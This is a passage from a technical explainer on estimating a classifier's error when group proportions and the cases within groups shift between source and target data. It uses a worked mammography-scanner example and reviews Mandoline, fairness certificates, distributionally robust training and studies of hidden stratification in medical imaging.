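1. It applies the rules to all source and target cases, and splits the labelled source cases into two parts.
2. From the first part and the target cases, it calculates weights that give each group the same share of the source as of the target.
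3. It applies the weights to the second part and calculates the weighted share of correct predictions.

If g_j is 1 for a case in group j and −1 for a case outside it, the case's weight is proportional to

exp(sum over j of δ_j g_j + sum over linked pairs j, k of δ_jk g_j g_k).

The user links pairs of groups that tend to occur together. Mandoline chooses the numbers δ that bring the weighted source as close as possible to the target in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. At the best δ, each group and each linked pair has the same share in the weighted source as in the target. With a single rule, the weights are q_g/p_g.

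Eight rules can produce 256 combinations of groups. Weighting each combination separately would require a source and a target count for every one, and many combinations would contain few cases. With four linked pairs, Mandoline estimates only 12 numbers. Pollsters use a similar method, called raking, when they know a population's totals by age and by region but not for each combination of the two. The drawback is that some shifts leave the weights unchanged. If a hospital began sending its older patients to scanner C without changing the overall share of older patients or of scanner C cases, the weights would stay the same unless the user had linked those two groups.

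The user can correct for unreliable rules by also supplying the probability that a case truly belongs to a group, given the rule's output. These probabilities change with the group proportions, as in the scanner C example, so the user cannot take them from source data alone. In simulations with two groups, the correction helped when the rules were moderately reliable and made no difference when they were useless or nearly perfect. Chen and colleagues left it out of most of their tests on real data.

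### What the error depends on

Chen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − ε, estimated and true target accuracy differ by at most the sum of three terms.

The first term measures the shift that the groups miss, and collecting more labels doesn't reduce it. For each group, it adds up the absolute differences between the source and target distributions of any unlisted property that affects accuracy, then averages these sums over the target's groups. Suppose the share of women with dense breasts rises from 40% to 60% among those scanned on C, which supplies a quarter of the network's scans. The term is 0.25 × (0.20 + 0.20), or 10 percentage points.

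The second term comes from noise that the user has not corrected in the rules. It is zero if the rules are always right or the supplied probabilities are exact. Otherwise it grows with the errors in those probabilities and with the largest weight.

The third term is sampling error:

M (c + 1) × square root of [ ln(4/ε) / n ],

where n is the number of labelled source cases, M is the largest estimated weight, and c is a constant that depends on the data and the measure of performance. For the hospital network, M is 5. With 10,000 labelled scans and ε at 5%, the term is at least 10.5 points, compared with the 1.7 points that Hoeffding's inequality gave for the same network. It is so large because the proof treats every case as if it might have the largest weight, although only the 500 scans from C do.

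The theorem is of little use as a margin because the user cannot calculate the first term without knowing the unlisted properties, and Chen and colleagues give no value for c. But it does show that finer groups, which can capture more of the shift, also add to the sampling error because they tend to raise the largest weight.

### Tests that changed only the proportions

The first test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and classifiers that label each face as male or female. The researchers divided the photographs so that about 1% were blurred in the source and 30% in the target. One classifier, the neural network ResNet-50, was right on 97.5% of sharp photographs and 91% of blurred ones, and its accuracy fell from 97.4% in the source to 95.6% in the target. Mandoline, using blur as its only group, estimated the target accuracy to within 0.16 percentage points on average over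 three training runs.

The second test used CivilComments, a collection of online comments that a classifier sorts into toxic and non-toxic. Labels record which of eight identities, such as "female", each comment mentions. The researchers made each of three targets by keeping a random fraction of the test comments for each combination of these labels.

The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and measured accuracy. The features column shows a common alternative to groups, in which a second classifier learns to tell source cases from target cases and its probabilities supply the weights. The last row comes from a different kind of test, described below.

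| Test | No adjustment | Weights from features | Weights from groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 1.96 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 1.74 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| CivilComments | 1.62 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| SNLI to MNLI | 6.2 | 5.5 | 3.6 |

On CivilComments, weighting by features did slightly better than weighting by groups. The difference is weak evidence about which is better in general, because with 45,180 source comments, sampling alone would give the source accuracy a standard error of about 0.12 points. Mandoline's more elaborate weights also showed no clear benefit over weighting each combination of groups by its frequency, which gave an average gap of 0.09 points. These two methods are equivalent on CelebA, where there is only one group.

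The researchers also replaced the identity labels with keyword rules, which marked a comment as mentioning men if it contained "man", "men" or "male". The average gap was 0.10 points, so moderately noisy groups did not make the estimates worse here.

Gaps this small are expected, because the researchers created both shifts by changing how many cases of each kind went into the target. The blurred target photographs were drawn at random from the same set as the blurred source photographs, so the group error rates in source and target could differ only by chance. On CelebA, where somewhat over 1,000 of the source photographs were blurred, chance alone would produce gaps of around 0.3 points. The tests confirm that the calculation works when its assumption holds, but they can't show how often it holds in practice.

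A related simulation with 1,000 source cases shows an advantage of choosing relevant groups. Once about as many irrelevant features as source cases had been added to the data, weighting by features was no better than making no adjustment, while Mandoline still removed about 94% of the gap.

### Tests on separately collected data

A natural shift, in which the target data come from a different dataset, tests the assumption itself. Chen and colleagues used eight publicly available language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The source was SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs from a single genre, and the target was MNLI, which covers many genres.

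Nobody had recorded groups that would explain this shift, so the researchers used the models' own outputs. They divided the cases into three groups by the answer the model predicted, and into six more by how uncertain the model was. The average gap between estimated and measured accuracy fell from 6.2 points to 3.6, and the largest from 15.6 to 5.9. When the researchers counted "contradicts" and "neither" as one answer, the average gap fell from 3.0 points to 1.6.

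The results for individual models are less reassuring:

| Model | Accuracy on SNLI | Estimated accuracy on MNLI | Measured accuracy on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on SNLI | 89.5% | 79.9% | 73.9% |
| RoBERTa, trained on both and other data | 91.1% | 88.7% | 89.9% |
| BERT, trained on MNLI | 78.6% | 79.6% | 84.6% |
| ALBERT, trained on MNLI | 72.3% | 76.8% | 80.1% |

Judging by their names, at least six of the eight models had been trained on MNLI, so the target was largely familiar to them. It was new to the model trained only on SNLI, which had the largest fall in accuracy and the least accurate estimate. Mandoline predicted that this model's accuracy would fall by about 10 points, but it fell by 16.

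Most of the missing 6 points must come from changes within the groups. Weighting each combination of groups separately gave the same largest gap as Mandoline, so matching the proportions better would not have helped. The model made more mistakes on MNLI than on SNLI when it gave the same answer with the same uncertainty.

How the weights were fitted also mattered. With the same nine groups, two other standard techniques produced gaps as large as 15.7 and 18.9 points, no better than making no adjustment.

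In another natural test, three models trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative were applied to other kinds of text, again with groups based on the models' outputs. The average gap between estimated and measured accuracy was 0.2 points on Amazon reviews, 3.8 on Yelp reviews and 4.7 on tweets. Accuracy was up to 23 points lower on tweets than on film reviews, so even the estimate for tweets was much better than none. But the gap was more than twenty times as large on tweets as on Amazon reviews, though the groups were made the same way, and a user would not know in advance how close the estimate would be on their own data.

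### How the choice of groups changes the estimate

The clearest evidence on choosing groups comes from HANS, a dataset designed to expose a shortcut in the same sentence-pair models. In every HANS pair, the second sentence uses only words from the first, as it does in many pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. The second sentence does not follow in only 1.7% of SNLI pairs with this kind of overlap, compared with half of HANS pairs. Chen and colleagues moved 1% of HANS, or 300 pairs, into the SNLI source, used the rest of HANS as the target, and added groups in stages.

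| Groups | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Word overlap | 16.9 |
| + signs that the second sentence does not follow, such as negation | 11.8 |
| + sentence structure | 6.9 |
| + the model's uncertainty | 5.9 |
| + output of a classifier that separates source from target | 0.6 |

Word overlap is the most obvious difference between the two datasets, but grouping by it alone gave a poor estimate. In most of the overlapping source pairs, the second sentence follows from the first, so the group's source accuracy gave little information about accuracy on pairs where it doesn't. The next three additions partly separated these two kinds of pairs.

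The last step worked for a different reason. The added classifier, a neural network, had learned to pick out the 300 HANS pairs in the source perfectly, so weighting by its output was close to measuring accuracy on 300 labelled target cases. That weighting alone gave an average gap of 1.2 points. This is a good argument for labelling a few target cases, but weak evidence for estimates made without them. Luck may also have helped, since an accuracy measured on 300 cases can have a standard error of up to 2.9 points.

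The researchers could see the gap shrink because they had the target labels. A user without labels would have seen five different estimates, with no direct way to tell which was best.

### A close estimate is not an upper bound

An average gap also doesn't show whether the estimates were too high or too low. On CelebA, the estimated accuracy of ResNet-50 was too high in all three runs, by 0.12 to 0.19 points, and that of ResNet-18 was too low in all three. A user who took the estimated error as a maximum would therefore have set it slightly too low for ResNet-50. The worst-group error would have been a safe bound, but at 9% it was about twice the measured error of 4.4%.

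A sampling margin can cover gaps between estimated and measured error as small as those on CelebA. It would not have covered the 6-point gap for the model trained on SNLI, whose error on MNLI was estimated at 20.1% and measured at 26.1%. With 5,000 equally weighted source cases, the normal approximation gives a margin of 0.9 points. Unequal weights would widen it, but probably not to 6 points.

Adding the largest gap from past tests would not give a guarantee either. All eight models were tested on the same pair of datasets, so their results are closer to one test of the assumption than to eight. The next target might differ more from its source than MNLI does from SNLI.

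### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Few recent studies compare group-based estimates with measured accuracy on newer models or clinical data. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to monitor medical AI, notes that most research focuses on detecting shifts without assessing their effect on performance.

Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026) make the closest recent comparison in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, using tabular data. Their method divides each feature and the model's predictions into ten bins, then weights the source data so that every bin has the same share as in the target data. This is Mandoline's optimisation problem without the noise correction and with bins in place of user-written groups. They measure error as the average distance between the predicted probability and the true label (0 or 1), not as the share of wrong decisions.

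They created 292 shifts by splitting people by one feature, such as age above or below the median, and putting most of one part into the target. The average gap was between 0.007 and 0.014, depending on how much the shift changed the model's error. When they also raised the share of positive labels from 20% in the source to 50% in the target, the average gap was between 0.031 and 0.064. Matching the features no longer guaranteed that the weighted source resembled the target.

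The tests on natural shifts used US census data from different states and years. Among shifts that raised the model's error by 0.24 to 0.34, the average gap was 0.055, compared with 0.163 to 0.186 for three other weighting methods. The gap was larger than in the simplest constructed tests, but the shifts were also larger. The method recognised 98% of the natural shifts as harmful, but all of them were harmful, so a method that always raised an alarm would have scored 100%.

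For medical images, recent work relies more on the classifier's confidence than on recorded groups. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, adjust confidence separately for each predicted class, which in effect treats the predicted classes as groups. Their tests include skin-lesion images from seven outside datasets, and the adjustment generally improved the estimates. It helped much less in a test on ordinary photographs where the target contained only the two classes rarest in training, and the average gap between estimated and measured accuracy fell from 27.0 points to 21.7. There, every prediction of one of the other classes is wrong, however reliable those predictions were in the source.

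Other studies address related questions. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranks six chest X-ray models without labels when they move between hospitals. In the best case, the correlation with the true ranking was 0.943, which for six models means that two adjacent models had swapped places. A hospital could use such a ranking to choose a model but would still not know that model's error rate. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) reweights the scores of 15 language models on MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, and finds that a new mix of subjects changes the scores but not the ranking. It does not compare the new scores with accuracy in use.

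*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) could help estimate the group error rates, the other half of the calculation. On hospital records, its method combined a few labelled cases with many unlabelled ones and estimated performance within groups more accurately than the labelled cases alone, by a factor of 5.3 for sex, 2.6 for race and 2.4 for age.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) mention group-based weights in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* but test feature-based weights. They used 12 tabular datasets and simulated faults that left some values missing from the target data. The average gap between estimated and measured accuracy was 3.4 points without adjustment and 2.6 with weighting. It fell to 1.7 when they also reproduced the missing values in the source data.

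They then tracked a model for 12 weeks as it predicted which subscribers would leave a music-streaming service. In the eighth week the model's performance dropped sharply, and their estimate did not reflect the drop. The share of subscribers who left had nearly doubled since the week before, for reasons the researchers could not establish, and neither the weights nor the simulated faults accounted for the drop in performance.

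## What happens when the cases within a group change?

The hospital network's expected error of 9.4% relies on group error rates that stay the same after deployment. Suppose the maker of scanner B releases a software update that changes how its images look, and the classifier's error rate on those scans rises from 8% to 16%. The network's true error is then

0.40 × 4% + 0.35 × 16% + 0.25 × 20% = 12.2%.

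The reweighted error is still 9.4%, because it uses the 8% that the developers measured before the update.

### Splitting the change in error

Write e'_g for the error rate of group g in the target. The change from source error to target error is then a sum of two parts:

target error − source error = sum over g of (q_g − p_g) e_g + sum over g of q_g (e'_g − e_g).

The first part, from the new proportions, is 3.6 percentage points, as before. The second, from the changed group error rates, is 0.35 × 8 = 2.8 points. Together they explain the rise from 5.8% to 12.2%.

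The reweighted error is too low by the same 2.8 points. Changes in different groups can cancel out. If the error rate on scanner C had fallen from 20% to 8.8% at the same time, the reweighted error would have been right by luck.

Another way to split the total is to weight the changes in error rates by the source proportions, which gives 2.0 points for changed error rates and 4.4 for new proportions. Compared with the first split, 0.8 points move from one part to the other because scanner B both gained share and got worse. The first split is more useful here because the network can calculate the part due to new proportions without target labels.

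A sampling margin does not cover the 2.8 points. The normal approximation gave a bound of 10.2% and the exact limits gave 11.1%, both below 12.2%.

### Why unlabelled data cannot reveal the new error rate

The network has plenty of unlabelled scans from scanner B, but they are not enough to determine the error rate. Suppose the classifier recalls 120 of every 1,000 women scanned on B, and 60 of the 1,000 have cancer. If it finds 50 of the cancers, it raises 70 false alarms and misses 10 cancers, for an error rate of 8%. If it finds only 10, it raises 110 false alarms and misses 50 cancers, for an error rate of 16%. The recall rate and the frequency of cancer are the same in both cases, and in principle the images could be too, with the cancers in different women.

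If we assume nothing about scanner B, the network's error rate on B's scans could be anything from 0% to 100%, and its overall error rate anything from 6.6% to 41.6%. Unlabelled scans can show that B's images have changed, but the change might have made them easier to read.

Every method that estimates the new error rate without target labels therefore adds an assumption. For example, Li and colleagues estimate error from a classifier's adjusted confidence, which requires a given confidence to correspond to the same accuracy in source and target. They report that their adjustment reduced estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks, compared with earlier methods. But if the adjusted confidence stays at 95% on scans that the classifier now gets wrong twice as often, the estimate won't reflect the extra errors.

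### How the worst-group error fails

The worst-group error of 20% is still a valid upper bound after the update to scanner B, because 16% is below 20%. For a hospital that uses only scanner C, the bound fails if the error rate on that scanner rises at all. For the network, the bound is 10.6 points above the reweighted error, so it fails only if the changes in group error rates, weighted by the network's proportions, add up to more than 10.6 points. An increase from 8% to 40% on scanner B would be enough, since it would raise the network's error to 20.6%.

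A smaller change within a group can push the error above a tighter bound. The developers' fivefold limit gave the network a bound of 11%, but its true error after the update is 12.2%.

### A group's error rate depends on the cases in it

A group's error rate can change even if the classifier treats every kind of case exactly as before, because the rate is an average over the group's mix of cases, and some cases are harder than others. Pfohl and colleagues explain this in their analysis of performance differences between groups. They consider six ways in which groups can differ, and even the best possible predictor does not guarantee equal performance across groups in any of them. They compare different groups in one population, but the same reasoning applies to one group in two places.

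For example, suppose the classifier errs on 20% of women with dense breasts and 4% of other women when it reads scans from B. If 25% of the source women scanned on B have dense breasts, the error rate is 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 4% = 8%. If 75% of the network's women scanned on B do, the error rate rises to 16%, even without a software update. If nobody records breast density, women with dense breasts form a hidden subgroup.

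### Evidence from hospitals

Vazquez Guillamet, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of Risk Models for Antimicrobial Resistance in Adult Patients With Sepsis*, started from a hypothesis very close to subpopulation shift. They expected patients with leukaemia, for instance, to have a similar risk of resistant infections at every hospital, and hospitals to differ only in the share of their patients who had leukaemia. They tested this on the records of 39,893 adults with sepsis at ten hospitals around St Louis. Their model predicted whether bacteria resistant to one or two common antibiotics had caused an infection.

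Patients with blood cancers made up 11.6% of sepsis patients at a large academic hospital and 2.9% at a community hospital in a poorer area, but the risk within this group also differed. Among blood-cancer patients whose sepsis began outside hospital, resistant bacteria caused 3.6% of episodes at the academic hospital and 10.3% at the community hospital. The 10.3% figure is imprecise because the community hospital had only 133 patients with blood cancer. For sepsis that began in hospital, the figures for this group ranged from 5.3% to 11.1%. The paper gives separate results for only three of the ten hospitals.

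These figures contradict the full assumption of subpopulation shift, but they do not show how much the group error rate changed. Suppose a classifier detects 60% of resistant infections and raises a false alarm for 10% of the other episodes at both hospitals. Its error rate on blood-cancer patients would be fairly similar at the two hospitals, 11.1% at the academic one and 13.1% at the community one. But it would miss 14 resistant infections per thousand episodes at the academic hospital and 41 at the community hospital.

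The researchers instead measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the positive predictive value over all levels of sensitivity. This area varied widely between hospitals, even within groups, and across groups it correlated with the frequency of resistant infections (0.79). It tends to rise with that frequency even when sensitivity and specificity don't change, so its variation is weak evidence that the model worked differently.

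A second study found large differences in accuracy between hospitals but does not show how much of them comes from changes within groups. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The model scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and the researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model detected 60% of sepsis cases.

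| Health system | Threshold | AUROC | Specificity | Visits with sepsis | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 83% | 4.1% | 18% |
| Oregon | 29 | 0.85 | 88% | 6.4% | 14% |
| Emory | 37 | 0.90 | 94% | 3.5% | 7% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 96% | 1.8% | 5% |

The last column follows from the sensitivity, the specificity and the frequency of sepsis. Every site had tuned the model on its own past patients before using it, so the table compares four versions. Wong and colleagues note that they cannot say how well the untuned model would have done.

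Case mix may explain part of the variation. Sepsis that begins in hospital is probably harder to predict, and only 39% of Michigan's sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 72% of Emory's. Length of stay may also matter. The median patient received 93 scores at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth, and each score is another chance of a false alarm. The researchers did not report separate results for the emergency department, the wards and intensive care, but they did compare AUROC across age, sex and ethnic groups at each site. It closely followed how common sepsis was in each group. Neither this study nor the one on resistant infections directly measures whether a classifier's error rate within each group stays the same from one hospital to another.

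### Reweighting within groups

If breast density is on record, the network can repair its estimate for scanner B by treating women with dense breasts as a separate group. In general, with x for the recorded features,

e'_g = sum over x of P_target(x | g) × P_source(error | x, g).

Of the developers' 2,500 labelled scans from scanner B, 625 show dense breasts, and the classifier gets 125 of them wrong (20%). It gets 75 of the other 1,875 wrong (4%). Weighting these error rates by the network's shares of 75% dense and 25% other gives an error rate of 16% for scanner B and 12.2% for the network.

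The correction widens the margin because it relies heavily on 625 scans. The standard error of the network's estimate rises from 0.50 to 0.62 percentage points, and the normal approximation gives a bound of 13.2%, three points higher than the uncorrected bound of 10.2%. Most of that increase comes from correcting the estimate rather than from the wider margin.

This repair assumes that women with the same recorded features have the same chance of an error in source and target. That holds if the features contain everything the classifier uses and the rule linking them to the label stays the same. Every combination of features in the target must also occur in the source, so the repair would not help after a software update that produced images unlike any in the test data.

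Pfohl and colleagues found in experiments on US census data that a shared label rule is plausible for some tasks and not others. They reweighted the whole population to match the features of each racial or ethnic group, then compared the model's performance on this weighted population with its performance on the group. Differences in features explained much of the gap in performance between the groups and the population when the model predicted income, but generally not when it predicted enrolment in public health insurance. This suggests that people with the same recorded features had different chances of being enrolled depending on their group.

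### Allowing a fixed distance for each group

A user who cannot model the change within a group can instead assume a limit on its size. Let d_g be the largest plausible total variation distance between the source and target distributions of cases and labels in group g. An error is an event, and the probabilities of any event under two distributions differ by at most their total variation distance. Therefore

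target error ≤ sum over g of q_g (e_g + d_g),

and the worst-group bound becomes the largest value of e_g + d_g. With a distance of 0.05 for every scanner, the network's bound rises from 9.4% to 14.4% and the worst-group bound from 20% to 25%.

This allowance is often far too large, because it covers the worst case, in which the whole change turns correct cases into wrong ones. In the example with dense breasts, the distance between the two mixes of women on scanner B is 0.50, but the error rate rises by only 8 points. With d_B at 0.50 and no change on A or C, the bound would be 26.9%, more than twice the true error rate of 12.2%.

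Unlabelled data can show that an assumed distance is too small, but no amount of it can show that the distance is large enough. If the images alone differ by 0.30, the images and labels together differ by at least 0.30, and possibly more if the labels have also changed.

### Certificates with and without within-group change

Kang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, set a single limit on the total change and let it cover both the proportions and the cases within groups. They measure the change by the Hellinger distance H, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. It splits neatly across groups:

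1 − H² = sum over g of √(p_g q_g) × (1 − H_g²),

where H_g is the distance between the source and target distributions within group g.

If only the proportions of the groups may change, every H_g is zero, and finding the highest possible error is a convex optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently. The result is tight, meaning some permitted target has exactly this error. The distance between the developers' mix of scanners and the network's is about 0.25. Among all mixes within that distance of the developers' mix, the highest error is 9.7%, barely above the network's 9.4%.

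If the cases within groups may also change, the same distance of 0.25 permits an error of about 32%. In the worst target, the kinds of cases that the classifier gets wrong have become much more common on every scanner.

Separate limits for each group give the user more control. For errors counted as right or wrong, the formula that Kang and colleagues use for a single group limits its new error rate to

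e_g + 2(1 − H_g²) √(H_g²(2 − H_g²) e_g(1 − e_g)) + H_g²(2 − H_g²)(1 − 2e_g),

provided that H_g² is at most 1 − √e_g. In the following table, the distance is the same for all three scanners and the network's proportions are exact.

| Distance within each group | Scanner A | Scanner B | Scanner C | Bound for the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 8% | 20% | 9.4% |
| 0.02 | 5.2% | 9.6% | 22.3% | 11.0% |
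| 0.05 | 7.2% | 12.2% | 25.9% | 13.7% |
| 0.10 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 32.4% | 18.7% |

The column for scanner C is also the worst-group bound. The user has to supply the distance, and a seemingly small one can double the network's bound. If B's error rate rises from 8% to 16%, the distance within B must be at least 0.088, so a user who assumed 0.05 would have set B's limit too low.

Kang and colleagues do not guarantee that their overall certificate is tight when the cases within groups change. But for a single group whose cases are scored as right or wrong, the formula above cannot be improved without further assumptions. The error reaches the formula's bound in a target where the cases the classifier gets wrong have become more common and nothing else has changed.

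Their original certificates have the narrower purpose of certifying fairness. The groups combine an attribute such as sex with the label, and the target must have the same frequency of each label for every value of the attribute. The scanner calculations here leave out that condition. They tested the certificates on six datasets, including income, reoffending and law school records, each with 30,000 randomly generated targets. When only the group proportions changed, the bound was usually close to the highest error among these targets. It was looser when cases within groups changed as well.

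### Hierarchical ambiguity sets

Reweighting and Hellinger distances deal poorly with cases unlike any in the source. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, allow such cases in a training method that extends Group DRO. Their hierarchical ambiguity set, the set of target distributions that the method prepares for, contains not only every mix of the training groups but also every mix of groups that have themselves changed:

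all sums over g of q_g Q_g, where each Q_g is within a distance ε_g of group g's training distribution.

The distance here is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far cases must move to turn one distribution into another. In this version, each case may move by at most ε_g in the neural network's internal representation, and its label may not change. Training minimises the worst group's average loss after moving every case in the most harmful direction.

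Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, propose a similar set for data from several environments, such as hospitals. They point out that ordinary Group DRO treats each group's training data as representative of the group, although samples are limited and conditions within an environment can change over time.

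The same idea gives a bound for a finished classifier. The user counts a source case as an error if the classifier gets it wrong or would get it wrong after some permitted movement. Suppose the classifier reads 10% of scanner B's scans correctly but would misread them after a movement of ε_B. B's limit then rises to 18%, and the network's bound rises from 9.4% to 12.9% if the limits for A and C do not change. The bound rises less when fewer cases lie near the classifier's decision boundary.

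To test their training method, Jo and colleagues took three image datasets and made the cases in the smallest group of each differ between the training and test data. In the celebrity dataset, for example, none of the blond men in the training data wore glasses, but all of those in the test data did. The table gives accuracy in the worst group. For the bird dataset, it uses corrected labels because the original ones put some species in the wrong class.

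| Change in the smallest group | Group DRO, no change | Group DRO, change | Hierarchical, no change | Hierarchical, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits turned by 90° | 73.1% | 65.9% | 73.6% | 71.8% |
| Waterfowl replaced by seabirds | 94.1% | 91.7% | 95.1% | 93.7% |
| Blond men with glasses | 89.3% | 59.8% | 90.4% | 72.1% |

The celebrity result shows how badly a worst-group bound can fail. A developer who relied on the ordinary test would have expected an error of at most about 11% from Group DRO, but the error on blond men with glasses was 40%. The change of bird species mattered much less, so a visible change within a group does not always do much harm. The hierarchical method lost less accuracy in all three tests, but its worst-group error on the celebrities still rose from under 10% to 28%. The method trains for a range of changes, and the actual change can fall outside that range.

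Jo and colleagues set each group's radius to ε/√n_g, where n_g is the number of training cases in the group, and tune ε. If the scanner developers used this rule with their source counts, C's radius would be 3.7 times A's. The rule makes sense for errors due to small samples. But a software update to scanner A could change its images just as much as an update to scanner C, however many scans from A the developers had collected.

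In *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, Shen, Lin and Wang (2026) say that the right radius for each group is generally unknown, so their method learns it from separate validation data during training. In their version of the celebrity test, worst-group accuracy was 59.2% with Group DRO, 72.4% with the hierarchical method and 82.8% with learned radii. The new procedure already reached 77.0% with all radii set to zero, so much of the improvement came from its other parts. In the test on online comments, learning a separate radius for each group gave 57.4%, slightly below the 57.9% with no radius.

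Validation data can help choose a radius that works well in training, but they cannot show how far a future target will move. In the digit test, the validation images already contained the same rotation as the test images. A hospital would not have validation data that reflected an unexpected software update before it happened.

If a network has no good reason to choose a particular distance, it can instead calculate how much change it could tolerate. If it can accept an error of up to 12%, the reweighted error leaves 2.6 percentage points to spare, before subtracting any margin for sampling error. The error rate could then rise to 10.5% on scanner A, 15.4% on B or 30.4% on C, provided the rates on the other scanners stayed the same. The network's engineers and radiologists may find it easier to judge whether such a rise is plausible than to choose a Hellinger distance.

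## What happens when the groups that matter are not recorded?

A group's error rate can also rise because of something that nobody has written down. Suppose 5% of the source women scanned on scanner A have had breast surgery, and the developers don't know which ones. The surgery leaves scars that the classifier often misreads, so it errs on 42% of these women's scans but only 2% of the others. Together they produce the 4% that the developers measured:

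0.05 × 42% + 0.95 × 2% = 4%.

The hospital network runs a follow-up clinic for surgical patients, so 30% of its women on scanner A belong to this hidden subgroup. Its error rate on A is 0.30 × 42% + 0.70 × 2% = 14%, and its total error is

0.40 × 14% + 0.35 × 8% + 0.25 × 20% = 13.4%.

The reweighted error is still 9.4%. Each scanner supplies the share of scans the network expected, so checking the recorded proportions would reveal no problem. As with the software update to scanner B, neither the sampling margins nor the fivefold limit's bound of 11% covers the true error. The worst-group error of 20% still holds as a bound for the network, but the error would exceed it at a hospital that used only scanner A if more than 45% of its women had had surgery.

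A hidden subgroup does not distort the estimate as long as its share of the group stays the same, because the group error rate already includes its errors. If its share changes from h to h', the target error changes by

q_g × (h' − h) × (error rate in the subgroup − error rate in the rest of the group).

For the network, this is 0.40 × 0.25 × 40 = 4 percentage points. The network knows only the first factor. Chen and colleagues' theorem about Mandoline contains a term for the same kind of shift, and the user can't calculate that term either.

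### How high can the hidden error rate be?

The recorded data do impose one limit, because a subgroup can't contain more errors than the whole group. The developers counted 280 errors on scanner A, and the hidden subgroup has 350 scans. Even if all 280 errors were on those scans, its error rate would be 80%. In general, if a subgroup makes up a share h of a group with error rate e,

subgroup error rate ≤ e/h, or 100% if e/h is larger than that.

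| Subgroup's share of its group | Limit on scanner A | Limit on scanner B | Limit on scanner C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8% | 16% | 40% |
| 25% | 16% | 32% | 80% |
| 10% | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| 5% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The error on small subgroups is therefore almost unconstrained. More labelled scans would not help, because the limit doesn't depend on how many there are. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) proves the equivalent result for a whole population, using the worst-case subpopulation error when the attributes include the entire input and label.

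The network can turn this limit into a bound by assuming a maximum growth for any kind of case. If no kind of case becomes more than k times as common within a group, the group's error rate is at most k × e_g, because each source error then counts at most k times. Allowing for sixfold growth on scanner A, as in the example, gives a bound of 24% for that scanner and 17.4% for the network. Allowing for only a doubling on all three scanners gives the network a bound of 18.8%, hardly better than the worst-group error.

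### Hidden stratification in medical images

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) showed that real test sets contain unrecognised subsets that can affect a model's performance. They call this "hidden stratification".

Their most striking example is a neural network that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube visible on the X-ray. A radiologist who reviewed the network's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The researchers labelled the drains in the test set and found them in 80% of the cases of collapsed lung. The network's AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Patients with a drain are already under treatment, so the network did worse on the patients who most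 needed a diagnosis. The overall AUROC of 0.87 would have misled a hospital that used the network to find untreated cases.

The researchers found a smaller gap in a system that detects hip fractures. It found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. Calculated from the overall figure alone, the e/h limit on the miss rate for subtle fractures was 32%. The actual rate of 10% was well below that limit but five times the overall miss rate. In a third dataset, of limb X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", the AUROC was 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Only 60% of the joint disease cases were originally labelled abnormal, so faulty labels may explain part of that gap. The researchers considered the gap unlikely to matter clinically.

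Newer evidence from mammography shows that comparing a classifier's accuracy across the usual groups, such as race and age, can miss a large gap. In *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, Woo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a classifier on 13,390 small regions of mammograms, some of which radiologists had marked for follow-up. Its accuracy was 92.6% overall, between 92.2% and 92.8% in each racial group, and between 91.6% and 93.3% in each age band. But it was 82.6% on regions with architectural distortion, where the breast tissue looks pulled out of shape. A hospital can count its patients by age before their scans are read, but it can't count the scans that show distortion until a radiologist has read them.

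### Searching for badly served subgroups

An expert found the chest drains by reading through the errors. Experts can also list possible subgroups in advance and label them, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did for hip fractures, but this misses any subgroup they don't think of. Both approaches take a lot of expert time, so researchers have tried to automate the search.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the X-rays of collapsed lungs by the network's internal features, then compared a cluster with a high error rate to one with a low error rate. Chest drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error cluster, which would have given an expert a good clue that drains were related to the errors. The same method failed on the limb X-rays, where degenerative disease appeared in similar shares of the two clusters (12% and 8%).

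*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) describes several later methods. Spotlight looks for dense regions of the feature space where the loss is high. Domino groups images that have similar content and on which the classifier makes similar mistakes, then finds a text description that fits each group. Konforti and colleagues warn that some of the groups these searches find are noise.

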